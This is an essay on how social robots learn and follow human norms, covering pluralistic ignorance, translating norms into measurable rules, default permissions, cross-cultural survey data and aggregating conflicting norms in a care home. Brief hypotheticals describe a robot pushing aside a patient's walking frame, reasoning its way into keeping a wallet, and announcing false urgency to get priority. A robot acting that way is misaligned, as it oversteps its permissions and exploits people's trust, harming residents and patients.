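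### What a norm is evidence of

The best reply to the argument is that a norm is evidence of what other people are relying on, which often matters morally, even though the norm doesn't make an action right.

An example from Kim and colleagues helps to defend following norms, though they don't offer it for that purpose. In some parts of the world, drivers pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and drivers on the main road expect this and make room. Elsewhere nobody expects it, and the same move could cause a crash. In both places, an action must bring about at least as much expected good as any other ethical action available. Asking drivers what they find acceptable shows which action meets this principle locally.

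The same is true in a library. Readers have planned their afternoon around silence, so a robot that chats takes away something they had good reason to count on. Their expectation is defeasible evidence that the robot should stay quiet, meaning that other facts, such as a fire, can outweigh or cancel it. If some staff expect a robot to serve white visitors first, their expectation is just as real, but they can't reasonably hold anyone to it. Judging what is reasonable requires an ethical standard that a survey of the staff can't supply.

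Kim and colleagues try to make such standards precise enough for a program. One of their tests would catch behaviour that a norm base might easily miss. Suppose people step aside when a hospital robot announces an urgent delivery, and the planner finds that announcing urgency on every trip saves time. An action plan, in their terms, pairs an action A with the reasons R that the agent takes to justify it. (They write C for the reasons, but C already stands for context here.) The plan of an agent a passes only if

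◇ₐ P(∀x (R(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ R(a) ∧ A(a))

In words, agent a can rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is physically possible (P) for everyone with these reasons to act on them while a's own reasons still hold and a acts too. For a machine, the agent is its software designer. Their example is an ambulance that always uses its siren to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this on every trip, drivers might well start ignoring sirens, and the reason for using one would disappear. The robot's constant announcements fail for the same reason. Observation is needed to find out whether people really would stop stepping aside.

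The result depends on the reasons someone writes down. Kim and colleagues don't defend their principles in detail or claim that passing every test makes an action right. Their approach does show that the norm base is incomplete, since a norm stored as (S, C, A, D_f, P) has no entry for why people want it.

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task is to find fair principles that people would endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than to discover which principles are true. By that standard, a designer would need to know whether people still accept a rule after thinking about it. Much research suggests that people often follow rules they wouldn't accept.

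### Seven troubles

In 2023, the philosophers Coggins and Steinert applied much of this research to robots and listed "seven troubles" for norm-compliant machines. They argue that someone who follows a norm hasn't necessarily acted well, and that a robot that follows norms may do things its users and society don't want. They believe that researchers in robotics and machine ethics tend instead to treat norms as good behaviour that a robot should simply learn.

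The criticized assumption, that norms benefit the community, does appear in the literature. Malle and colleagues introduce norms as rules that people are expected to follow "for the benefit of the community as a whole", although their formal definition doesn't mention any benefit.

Three of the problems (bias, paternalism and the tyranny of the majority) concern whose norms a robot adopts. Two others concern norms that go out of date or that robots themselves change. The remaining two are harder to deal with for anyone who measures norms, because a whole community can appear to support a norm that most of its members would gladly drop.

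Coggins and Steinert call work on norm-following robots worthwhile and recommend that roboticists use social science, update norm bases over time and involve users, including marginalised ones, in the design. Their argument about harm rests on studies of people and on imagined examples of robots, so it shows how a norm-following robot could do harm but not how often one would.

### Norms that most people privately reject

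*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when members of a group share a mistaken belief about what the others think. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a well-known case among American college students in the 1990s. Many students disliked the heavy drinking on campus but thought few others did. They drank anyway, largely because they feared that abstaining would cut them off from friends who seemed committed to it. Each student who drank to fit in gave the others more reason to believe that everyone approved.

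In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found the same pattern behind a far worse practice, racial segregation in neighbourhoods. He showed that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict segregation, which was by then a minority position. Opponents kept their views to themselves, and the practice went unchallenged.

Votes don't necessarily reveal people's private views. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes a survey from around 1930 in which most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them. Those who favoured admission wrongly believed they were in the minority.

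Such mistakes are still common. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) studied Americans' support for diversity and inclusion. According to JBHE's *Study Finds Americans Are Underestimating the Country’s Overall Support for Diversity* (2025), participants considered 15 statements in favour of diversity. Actual support averaged 82.26%, but participants put it at 55.05%. (Some of the 27-point gap may come from people who claimed more support than they felt, to make a good impression.)

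People misjudge the norms of large groups partly because they can't observe everyone, so they judge by the most visible members. Those willing to speak up tend to hold the group's distinctive values most strongly. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* mentions prison guards, among whom the most hardline tended to see themselves as spokesmen for the rest, and a vegetarian dormitory where one very visible enthusiast made strict eating rules look more popular than they were.

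A robot would judge a community by the same visible members. The nurses who volunteer to play the Norm Learning Game may well be the ones who care most about the rules, and a robot that learns from reprimands learns from the people who give them. A robot that only watches students drink won't detect their reluctance. Asking "What are you supposed to do here?" doesn't help much either, because a student who privately hates the drinking can truthfully answer that one is supposed to join in.

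Whether the robot has made a mistake depends on the definition of a norm. On Brennan's account, there may be no norm, since too few people hold the attitudes a norm requires. On Bicchieri's, the norm is real but rests on false beliefs. On Malle's, the robot is right as long as people follow the rule and outwardly demand it. A robot that follows the rule adds to the problem because people may take its behaviour as further evidence that the norm is popular, as Coggins and Steinert observe.

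### Norms that people keep out of habit

People can also keep following a norm they know is bad. Coggins and Steinert call these norms "paths of least resistance", a phrase from the sociologist Allan Johnson. He compares them to a familiar route across a city that people keep using because looking for a better one takes effort.

Their example is a company where nearly everyone believes that male and female managers deserve equal respect. Staff still listen less carefully to instructions from female managers and disparage the women when they are out of earshot. Most don't notice they do this, and those who do would have to start an argument to stop it. Kim and colleagues call the same gap between belief and conduct "bounded ethicality".

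Suppose the company asks its staff to help design a robot. People tend to treat male-sounding voices as more authoritative, so the staff might choose a male voice for a robot that gives orders and a female voice for one that looks after people. They would then be building in a norm that they all claim to reject. The opposite choice can also cause problems, because staff may complain about taking orders from a female-sounding robot without realising why it irritates them. This worry seems realistic, since men have reacted differently to firm refusals from male- and female-presenting robots.

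Surveying people and observing them can produce different norms. If a designer asks whether staff should interrupt women more than men, everyone will say no, and the norm base will have no such entry. But a robot that sits in on meetings to learn when people let each other finish may learn to talk over women.

### Does it help to ask two questions?

A standard way to detect pluralistic ignorance, which Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* sets out, is to ask people for their own attitude and for their estimate of the group's average. The researcher then averages the personal answers and compares the result with the estimates. On a ward, a designer could add a count of how many nurses actually follow the norm. With made-up figures, three norms might look like this:

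| Why the norm persists | Nurses who personally approve | Nurses' average estimate of approval | Nurses who follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses support it | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Nurses misjudge each other | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Habit | 30% | 35% | 90% |

A robot that only watches can't tell these norms apart. Asking both questions lets the designer see that the second norm is based on a mistake. This improves on the generation and detection tasks and requires one extra question per norm.

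The two questions work less well for habits. The third row applies only if the designer already suspects a norm and has asked about it. Staff who don't notice that they interrupt women won't suggest the question, so someone has to watch them first and then ask about any patterns.

The personal question also has to be anonymous. Coggins and Steinert suggest using focus groups to find out whether people endorse a norm, but people in a focus group would have to answer in front of the colleagues whose disapproval they fear. An anonymous survey followed by a discussion of its results seems safer. Isenberg and Brauer report that telling people the true figures can correct their misperceptions. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) also tested the effect on conduct. Some new students discussed pluralistic ignorance about drinking,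 while others discussed how to make their own decisions about it. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. So ward staff who discover an unwanted norm may be able to get rid of it instead of programming it into the robot.

Deleting every norm with low approval would be a mistake, though. Nurses may be sick of disinfecting their hands between patients, but the patients still need them to do it. A norm can also be wrong despite high approval, as segregation was when most white Americans sincerely approved of it. Private approval is also a fact about people, so deriving an "ought" from it is no easier than deriving one from their conduct. Designers can use the two questions to find norms to reopen for discussion, but they need the discussion itself to decide what to do with those norms.

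### How quiet is "quiet"?

Even if a norm is sound and everybody wants it, the planner can't use a sentence like "Be quiet in the reading room" until someone has turned it into something the robot can measure or avoid.

One option is a limit on sound. Suppose the robot's motors produce 50 decibels at a distance of one metre. In open space, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a reader hears 44 decibels at two metres and 38 at four. If the limit is 40 decibels at the nearest reader's ear, the robot has to stay a little over three metres away from everyone, which few library aisles allow.

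Another option is a speed limit, which makes the motors quieter but keeps the robot in the room for longer. A third is to ban certain actions, such as speaking, but this doesn't make the motors quieter. These versions of the same norm conflict. For example, a sentence whispered at 38 decibels meets the sound limit but breaks the ban on speech. It would probably distract a reader more than a steady hum at the same level, because the reader can follow the words.

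The strength of a norm doesn't automatically carry over to a robot either. If people rated talking in a library at −0.6, they were judging a person who talks, not a machine that hums at 41 decibels. The designer could have readers in the library rate the robot at several speeds and distances, much as the MANNERS-DB raters judged a robot in a living room, but that would be measuring a new norm.

Broad norms are even harder to turn into rules. Malle and colleagues count "showing respect" as a norm, but a robot can't follow it by keeping some quantity below a limit. For a hospital ward, a designer might translate respect into knocking, using surnames and covering patients during transport. A robot could do all of these things and still discuss a patient with her daughter as if the patient weren't there.

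### Exceptions that nobody mentions

People state a rule and leave out the exceptions because everyone knows them. Any nurse would endorse the rule "Don't touch patients' belongings", but she will also grab a patient's phone before it slides into the washbasin and lift a handbag off the floor so that a bed can pass. She would probably not mention either case in a survey about the norm.

Malle and colleagues list exceptions among the open questions for robots that learn norms. They think that specifying everything in advance may be too cumbersome and that learning from observation alone is misleading. For example, if an exception comes up once in 500 encounters with patients' belongings, a robot that watches 100 encounters has an 82% chance of seeing none. A robot that does see one may draw the wrong lesson. The update formula that Sarathy and colleagues use would treat a nurse who rescues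 a phone as a source denying the norm, which would weaken the robot's belief in it.

NormBank's conditions on setting, role and activity can capture exceptions that someone has thought of. To handle new ones, a robot would need to know the norm's purpose. If the entry for a rule against handling patients' belongings recorded that it protects their property and privacy, a planner could infer that rescuing a patient's phone serves that purpose but reading its screen doesn't. However, a robot could also use the purpose to justify breaking the rule when it shouldn't. For example, it might conclude that a patient's wallet would be safer in the robot's storage compartment. A designer might therefore let the recorded purpose justify only small, reversible exceptions and have the robot ask before making any others.

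### What about actions that nobody listed?

However long the norm base grows, a robot will eventually consider an action that no norm mentions. Malle and colleagues observe that there are infinitely many prohibitions, and people are bad at reporting even the common ones. The planner therefore needs a default, which can be to allow everything that no norm forbids, as Tan and colleagues do, or to forbid everything that no norm allows, as Scheutz and Little do.

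A hospital robot carrying medicine down a corridor at night might find a walking frame blocking its way outside a patient's door. Its norm base has no entry about walking frames. If unlisted actions are allowed, the robot pushes the frame three metres along the wall and delivers the medicine on time. An hour later the patient gets up, reaches for the frame where she left it, and falls. If unlisted actions are forbidden, the robot stops and the medicine is late, even if the frame is a spare that nobody needed.

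Which default does less harm depends on how often unlisted actions turn out to be wrong and how bad the mistakes are. Let q be the chance that people would forbid the action, H the harm of doing it when they would, and R the cost of refusing an action that they would have allowed. The expected costs are

allowed unless forbidden: q × H

forbidden unless allowed: (1 − q) × R

If one unlisted action in twenty is wrong (q = 0.05), the strict default is better only when H is more than 19 times R. A patient's fall is surely more than 19 times as bad as a late delivery, but moving a chair in a waiting room without permission is not. A designer would therefore do better to sort actions by the harm they could cause than by whether anyone can undo them, since the robot could easily have pushed the frame back.

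The strict default also makes planning easier. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* warns that comparing every possible course of action with the agent's whole store of norms could overwhelm a computer. Ten possible actions at each of six steps give a million sequences to consider, but allowing only three actions at each step reduces that to 729.

But under a "forbidden unless allowed" default, a robot can still do harm by stopping, for example in a corridor while staff are rushing a bed through. The designer therefore has to list waiting as a permitted action with its own conditions, such as moving to the wall first. The default's safety also depends on how the designer words the list. If it permits the robot to "move small obstacles", the walking frame probably counts as one, and the strict robot pushes it away just as the permissive one did.

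### Do people hold robots to human norms?

All of this assumes that a robot should do what a person should do in its place. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people share this assumption. Across two online experiments, 316 people read about a runaway train in a mine. The train would kill four miners unless a repair worker diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill one. The repair worker was a human for some participants and a robot for others.

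Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to divert the train, and they blamed it more than the human if it did nothing. They generally thought it permissible for the human to divert the train, but they blamed the human more for doing so than for doing nothing. A robot programmed to copy the choice that drew less blame for a human would therefore have done nothing, which is the choice people blamed a robot for most.

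Later work by largely the same group somewhat revises the earlier findings. *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 studies with more than 7,000 participants, some of them in Japan. People had broadly similar views about what humans and robots should do, but they still blamed them differently for doing nothing. The researchers suggest that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible decision but not with a robot, though their evidence for this is mixed.

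On the larger body of evidence, human norms are a reasonable first guess for a robot even in a life-and-death dilemma, but people may be less forgiving when it fails to act. Those dilemmas involve runaway trains, though, and norms about everyday manners, such as how to behave in a library, could differ more. In one of the studies that Lawrence reviewed, people preferred a robot to wait for the lift away from the queue. This makes sense if a queue exists because everybody's time matters equally, since an idle robot's time doesn't matter to anyone. But a robot carrying a patient's medicine arguably has the patient's claim to a place in line.

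A designer could check this easily by running the detection task with two groups, asking one "Are you forbidden to do this here?" and the other "Is this robot forbidden to do this here?" With 100 people in each group, if 80% of one and 60% of the other said yes, the difference would be more than three times its standard error, and so unlikely to be chance. The designer could add the norms on which the two groups agreed directly to the norm base.

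### Norms that only robots need

Comparing the two groups would still miss norms that have no human version. A nurse who walks in on a half-dressed patient looks away and remembers little. A robot that turns its camera away has followed the human norm, but if it recorded the first two seconds, a technician or anyone who breaks into the hospital's computers can watch them later. Norms about staring don't cover how long a robot may keep a recording, who may watch it, or whether the robot may send it to other robots.

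Ayub and Wagner's Pepper robot learned that it could listen in a bathroom but not watch. A fuller set of norms for recording would also have to cover how recordings are stored, who can access them and how people are told about them. These norms would have to vary by context, since a patient may want the robot to keep a video of her fall and delete one of her bath. Other norms of this kind concern what a robot should disclose because people can't tell by looking. A robot might have to make clear when a human operator is controlling it from another room. One with a nurse's bedside manner might have to tell patients that it can't increase their painkillers.

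None of the methods for learning norms from people will produce these rules. Participants who look at a picture of a ward and list what they are not allowed to do there won't mention keeping footage for more than a day. A robot can't learn that rule by watching nurses either, because nurses have no footage to delete.

A rule that only the robot can follow isn't strictly a norm by Malle's definition, because there is no prevalence to measure among humans. Patients can still demand that a robot delete its recordings, and a designer can ask them how strongly they feel about it. But patients who have never lived with such a robot may not know what to ask for, so the hospital would first have to explain what the robot can record.

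## Whose norms should a robot follow?

A care home wants its robot to make rounds at night. One resident sleeps with her door closed, and the manager has to decide whether the robot may open it to check that she hasn't fallen.

The resident doesn't want the robot to come in, because it is her bedroom. Her son wants the robot to look in every hour and send him a message. The night nurse would like fewer rounds but dreads false alarms caused by blankets on the floor. The company that owns the home wants a record to show inspectors. The robot's manufacturer would rather keep it in the corridor, where nobody will trip over it in the dark. Lawmakers expect the home to protect the resident's safety and her privacy.

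Any of these groups could be the community whose norms the robot should store. Malle's definition ties every norm to a community, S, but a designer still has to choose S. In an invented example, opening a closed bedroom door at night might have a force of −0.8 among residents and +0.7 among their relatives, and each value could be accurate for its group.

### Who could count as the community?

The people in the building have the most direct claim to set the robot's norms. They live with its mistakes, and they know things outsiders wouldn't guess, such as which resident panics when someone comes up behind her. But who is in the building changes during the day. A care home might contain forty residents and two nurses at night, then add a dozen visitors, a hairdresser and a plumber in the afternoon. If everyone present counts equally, six visitors can outvote two residents in the residents'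 own lounge. If only regular users count, the robot ignores the norms of people who only pass by it. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), a survey about a cleaning robot in Germany and Japan, describes such chance encounters as a major gap in earlier research, which concentrated on people who use robots.

If the institution chooses the norms, somebody is answerable for them. The home's management can write its norms down, keep them the same across shifts and change them after a complaint. But management also has its own interests. Suppose staff wake residents at six so that the night shift can finish the washing before it leaves. The staff all do this and expect it of each other, so it passes Malle's test for a norm, but the residents would rather sleep.

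Outsiders may notice such habits when insiders no longer do, which is the best reason to consult the wider public. Taxpayers also fund some of the care, and many will need a place in a home one day. But survey respondents don't have to live with the results of their answers, and many, like the fairly young online workers in Malle's generation study, would be guessing about life in a care home.

Expert designers understand how the robot works. They know, for example, that it may need its camera to steer around the bed, so it couldn't follow a rule to enter without looking. They are less reliable judges of what residents want. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Companion robots for older people*, compared the preferences of older people and roboticists in South West England and found that the roboticists undervalued eye contact, obeying commands and personalisation, all of which the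 older people liked. The older people most often chose a robot cat called Joy for All, while the roboticists most often chose Paro, a robot seal.

Experts can also share a background. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) comes from a team based entirely in North America and Europe. The team interviewed experts with other perspectives, including some from Asia and Australia, but had not yet discussed the checklist with anyone who could offer a Global South perspective.

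A fifth answer is to follow local norms within fixed limits. *A/IS culture and context* collects passages from *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidance from the engineers' association IEEE on autonomous and intelligent systems. The guidance advises designers to identify the norms of the community where a system will work, such as a nursing home. Universal human rights limit which of those norms the system may adopt. A care robot can adjust how often it checks on a patient to suit that patient's wishes, but it should refuse a user who wants it to insult certain social groups.

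This is the most defensible of the five answers, because it leaves room for local custom without letting prejudiced staff decide how the robot treats visitors. But rights are general and can conflict. At two in the morning, the resident behind the closed door has a right to both privacy and protection, and somebody has to decide which matters more. Rights also don't settle most everyday disputes, such as whether the robot should greet people aloud.

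### Do residents, relatives and staff disagree?

*Improving a Mobile Telepresence Robot for People With Alzheimer Disease* reports interviews about a robot that lets relatives check on someone at home through a video call. Nine family caregivers rated it 8.1 out of 10 on average, clinicians 7.4, and people with cognitive impairment or dementia, whom the camera would show, 6.4. This order fits the idea that people rate a robot higher when they are the ones controlling it. But the groups were very small, and the interviewees attributed the lower scores to missing features, so the gap doesn't show that people with dementia objected to the surveillance.

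*Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* describes a robot that made video calls in care homes. Relatives who couldn't visit were grateful for it. Staff were divided, and some lost their enthusiasm when residents became agitated after a call. A call could therefore please a daughter but upset her mother, whom a nurse would then have to calm down.

People can also have mixed feelings. *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* describes a workshop where professionals and members of the public were open to robots and sensors that could detect falls, but worried about extra work, misuse and worse care. Participants in all three studies gave their views on robots in general, not on particular norms, so the studies don't show how much these groups' norm sets would differ.

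### Biased lists, paternalism and majority rule

Three of Coggins and Steinert's seven troubles concern the choice of community. The first is bias in the list of norms. They imagine a company in western Europe that asks people in the service industry how a receptionist robot should behave. Most expect visitors to uncover their faces indoors, so the robot politely asks everyone to do so, including Muslim women who cover themselves for religious reasons. (Coggins and Steinert mention the hijab, but a niqab would fit the case better because a hijab normally leaves the face uncovered.) The people surveyed need not have meant any harm, since the bias arises because they didn't think of visitors unlike themselves.

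Their second objection is that a robot becomes paternalistic when a selected group decides what is good for everyone else. For example, a company might build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, and so force its users to speak politely. Coggins and Steinert also worry about medical robots that tell patients to lose weight without consulting them.

This objection is strong against robots that enforce norms on people but much weaker against robots that only follow them. A robot that never swears doesn't take away anyone's choices. Some enforcement isn't paternalistic either, because paternalism means restricting people for their own good. A robot that asks a visitor to lower his voice because other people are asleep is restricting him for their sake.

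Users could choose the norms themselves, but then a majority can impose its wishes on everybody else. If 51% of users want a norm and 49% don't, nearly half of them will think a robot that follows the vote is behaving wrongly. A designer could require a much larger majority, but a large majority can also be bigoted. Coggins and Steinert add that this requirement may entrench what John Stuart Mill called dead dogmas, ideas that people accept because hardly anyone questions them.

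They recommend participatory design, in which users and other affected people help design the robot, and inclusive design, which makes sure that marginalised groups are among them. This is a good remedy for bias, since one woman who covers her face could easily have corrected the receptionist's list. It is less effective at protecting a minority from being outvoted. If three of forty residents object to a norm, inclusive design ensures that the other thirty-seven hear them, but the three still lose the vote, so they need a limit that the vote can't override.

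The norms gathered through participation also depend on who can take part. *User-Centered Design of Companion Robot Pets Involving Care Home Resident-Robot Interactions* recruited 65 residents, staff and relatives from five homes, all with managers willing to participate, so its participants don't represent homes whose managers refused. In the nursing home among the five, many residents had dementia, mental health conditions or hearing impairments and depended heavily on staff. Such residents have the most at stake and the greatest difficulty joining a discussion, especially one that includes the staff who wash and dress them.

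### How much do norms differ between countries?

In 2019, Li, Milani and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China what a household robot should do when norms conflict (*Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*). Participants rated each option from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Situation | What the robot does | US | China | Variation explained by country |
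|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Enters at once | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Judges it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |
| A person walks towards the robot on the wrong side of a hallway | Keeps to its own side | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4.1% |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Tells everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
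| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |

The two groups preferred different options in the bathroom and outfit scenarios. In the hallway, both wanted the robot to give way, although the Chinese participants objected less to a robot that kept to its side. At the dinner, both thought it best for the robot to tell only the owner, but they disagreed sharply about whether it could stay silent.

Li and colleagues suggest that this last difference comes from attitudes to food allergies, which are less common in Asian countries and taken less seriously there. If so, the two groups may have a similar norm about protecting guests but different beliefs about the danger. A designer who stored "keep quiet at dinner" as a Chinese norm would then be recording a belief about allergies, and a robot that knew the guest's medical history should ignore that norm.

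Country explained little of the variation in the other ratings. If ratings for entering the bathroom at once followed bell curves, a randomly chosen American would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries didn't differ. A robot that chose its behaviour by its owner's nationality would often be wrong. The samples differed in more than nationality. The Americans were almost ten years older on average, and 49% of them were men, compared with 36% of the Chinese participants. Li and colleagues reported only the 6 most informative of their 15 scenarios, which may make the countries look more different than they are.

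Another scenario shows that the choice of respondents can decide the outcome. Participants imagined that their own robot had witnessed an accident. Across both countries, they preferred a robot that gave evidence only on its owner's instructions (5.40) to one that always told the truth (4.71). Americans rated the truthful robot 4.70 when the owner wasn't responsible for the accident but 3.99 when the owner was. Every participant answered as the owner, and someone hurt in the accident would probably have answered differently.

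A much larger survey suggests that everyday norms have a lot in common worldwide. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as singing, eating or arguing, were in each of 10 situations, including a library, a bus and a funeral. People in different societies ranked these 150 combinations similarly, and Eriksson and colleagues describe the differences between societies as relatively small.

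Societies that give more weight to care and liberty than to loyalty, authority and purity have more permissive norms overall, but they are stricter about behaviour that bothers other people. Scores for this moral outlook ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each additional point was associated with a rise of 0.28 in average appropriateness, rated from 1 to 6, so the predicted gap between the two countries is about 0.9 points.

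A robot maker could reasonably start with one set of library norms for many countries and correct it locally. It would need more caution in a care home, because at least 55% of the participants were students, their average age was 27, and none of the ten situations was a home or a hospital. Eriksson and colleagues also asked about people's conduct, not robots'. They left out questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia, and about both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, to satisfy local ethics reviews. A norm base built from such data would have gaps on the behaviors a community may be most sensitive about.

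### When the average hides a dispute

Suppose the home asks its forty residents about nightly room checks. Twenty want them and score them +1, and the other twenty forbid them and score them −1. The average is

(20 × 1 + 20 × (−1)) / 40 = 0

On Malle's scale, that is a permission, the same entry that forty residents who didn't care either way would produce. The robot would then treat the checks as optional and look into whichever rooms were on its way, waking some residents who had forbidden the checks and skipping some who had asked for them.

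Averaging real ratings can mislead in the same way. American participants gave a robot that ignores the guest's allergy an average rating of 1.66, while Chinese participants gave it 4.21. An equal mix of the two groups would give it an average of 2.9.

A norm base can avoid the mistake by storing the demands for and against an action separately. The divided home then has 0.5 for and 0.5 against, and the indifferent one has 0 and 0. If going against a resident's demand carries a penalty of 8 points, the expected penalty in the divided home is 4 points whether the robot enters a room or stays out. The planner still can't choose between the two, but it can detect that either choice will probably wrong somebody and ask.

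Asking each resident works here because she can decide about her own room. It wouldn't settle a dispute about a camera in the lounge, which records either everyone there or no one.

### A majority for the impossible

Voting can fail even when everybody's view is perfectly workable. Three residents vote on three norms for their home:

| | 1. Greet every visitor aloud on arrival | 2. Visitors may come in quiet hours | 3. Never speak in quiet hours |
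|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | yes | yes | no |
| Resident B | yes | no | yes |
| Resident C | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

A robot that followed A's norms would greet visitors aloud at any hour. One that followed B's would never have to break the silence, as long as visitors obeyed the ban on coming in quiet hours. One that followed C's would let visitors in without a word. Each of the three norms has majority support, so when a daughter arrives in quiet hours, the robot has to greet her aloud and also say nothing, which none of the residents voted for. The designer might not notice the problem, because the robot can follow all three norms until somebody visits in quiet hours.

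In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond simple majority voting. When a group votes on logically connected statements, no voting procedure can meet all of these requirements: accept any combination of individually consistent views, count everyone equally, decide every statement by the same rule using only people's votes on that statement, and always produce a complete and consistent result. The home therefore has to give up at least one of them.

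The home could require a larger majority. Suppose a norm needs the support of more than two thirds of the forty residents, or at least 27. At most 13 residents can then have rejected each norm that passes. If all three norms passed, there would be at most 3 × 13 = 39 rejections, so at least one resident would have accepted all three. No resident with a workable view does that, so the three can't all pass. For norms that clash only when k of them are combined, the required share is more than (k − 1)/k, which is more than half for two norms and more than 90% for ten. This keeps the norms consistent but leaves many questions without one. With only three residents, a norm would need all three votes, none would pass, and the robot would use its default.

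The home could instead vote on the norms one at a time and drop any norm that clashes with those already adopted. The last norm voted on is then dropped, so whoever sets the order determines the outcome. If the order is 1, 2, 3, the robot ends up with A's view, and if it is 1, 3, 2, with B's.

Residents could also vote on whole norm sets. Three residents who each prefer a different set would tie, but a larger group usually wouldn't. If 15 of the 40 residents share A's view, 13 share B's and 12 share C's, the robot follows A's. It would then speak in quiet hours, although 25 residents voted against that. But the robot can at least follow this whole set, and some residents want it.

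### Separate norm bases and weighted votes

A designer might try to avoid voting by giving the robot a separate norm base for each group or person. This works well in private rooms, where the robot can check on one resident every hour and leave her neighbour alone. In the lounge, both are present and the robot needs a single answer. Separate norm bases also make it tempting for designers to sort people by appearance, religion or nationality, and the ratings from the United States and China show that nationality would be a poor guide. The robot should load the norm set a person has chosen rather than guess one from how she looks.

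Weighted votes let some people count for more. Residents might get more weight than staff because they live there, or a nurse might get more weight on medication. But weights don't remove the clash among the three norms unless they give one person nearly all the power. Each norm has one opponent, so it fails only if that opponent has at least half of the total weight. Weights of 3, 1 and 1 would remove the clash, but the resident with weight 3 would then decide every vote.

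Dividing the decisions by subject can still give the robot norms that it can't follow together, though it seems fairer. The home could let management decide about greetings, relatives about visiting times and residents about noise. Management wants a spoken greeting so that everyone knows who has come in, relatives want to visit whenever they can, and residents want quiet. Each decision is sensible on its own, but someone still has to check the combined set and send it back to the groups.

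### Arguing instead of counting

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes software that evaluates the parties' arguments instead of counting their votes. Each party has its own set of norms and a representative inside the program. The program builds arguments from these norms, records which arguments attack which others, and looks for groups of arguments that don't attack one another and can counter every attack from outside the group.

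Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. Under the parents' norms, the house should tell them and not the police. The manufacturer's norms also count against calling the police, because it wants to protect its customers' privacy. Legal norms require the call. The teenager could object that the smoking is medical, but the house has observed that it isn't. This leaves two consistent sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against.

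The program then compares the values behind the two groups. In the example, legality ranks first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers and health. Liao and colleagues consider two ways of comparing the values. In the first, a group wins if, for every value in the other group, it has one that ranks at least as high, and the reverse isn't true. Under this method, the house calls the police because legality ranks highest. Under the second method, the two groups tie.

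If legality and responsibility swapped ranks, the first method would have the house tell only the parents. The ranking therefore decides the case, and Liao and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied it. They say they don't want the law to win automatically, but it wins here when legality ranks first. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives a more recent account with three stages. The program first compares the arguments, then combines the parties' norms. If both stages fail, it uses rules about which party takes precedence in that context. The program therefore chooses a winner only as a last resort, but somebody still has to write those rules. One advantage is that the program can explain its decision by listing the arguments it accepted and rejected.

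People who discuss their norms can come up with options that weren't on the ballot. Suppose the three residents talk and discover that A wants greetings only so that visitors feel welcome. The robot could show a greeting on its screen in quiet hours and speak at other times, which changes the first norm in a way everyone can accept. Discussion may also bring people's views closer together, making contradictory majorities less likely. But it doesn't guarantee agreement, and confident speakers can dominate a meeting as easily as a majority can dominate a vote. Residents may also hide what they think from the staff they depend on.

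Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that a robot shouldn't store all of its norms as finished entries. They draw on the idea of the extended mind, which holds that a person's thinking can include things outside the head, such as a notebook. On their view, norms exist partly in the cues and exchanges between people and machines. People and robots may need to negotiate on the spot which situations are relevant and what a norm requires in them.

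In the care home, the robot might meet the daughter at the door during quiet hours, show her a message that people are resting, and ask the nurse whether she may come in. The nurse knows that the mother is awake and has been waiting all day, which no norm base could have contained. This is a convincing account of how people handle incomplete rules, but it would be a poor way to handle every rule. A nurse can't negotiate with a robot forty times a night, and a resident who has to defend her closed door again to each new shift doesn't really have a right to privacy. Negotiation suits the details of a norm and unforeseen cases, but protections for weaker people should stay fixed.

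### Who answers for the norm base?

Laws fix some of the entries before any vote. In the United States, federal rules for nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, give residents the right to receive the visitors they choose, when they choose, as long as this doesn't impose on other residents' rights. Residents of such a home couldn't simply vote to turn visitors away in quiet hours. Their main choice would be whether the robot greets visitors aloud or stays silent.

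Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This could apply to a robot that frightened a resident with dementia into handing over money, but it doesn't determine whether a robot should knock. Standards leave such questions open too. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes how developers can identify the values of the people a system affects and take them into account during design, but it doesn't supply the norms.

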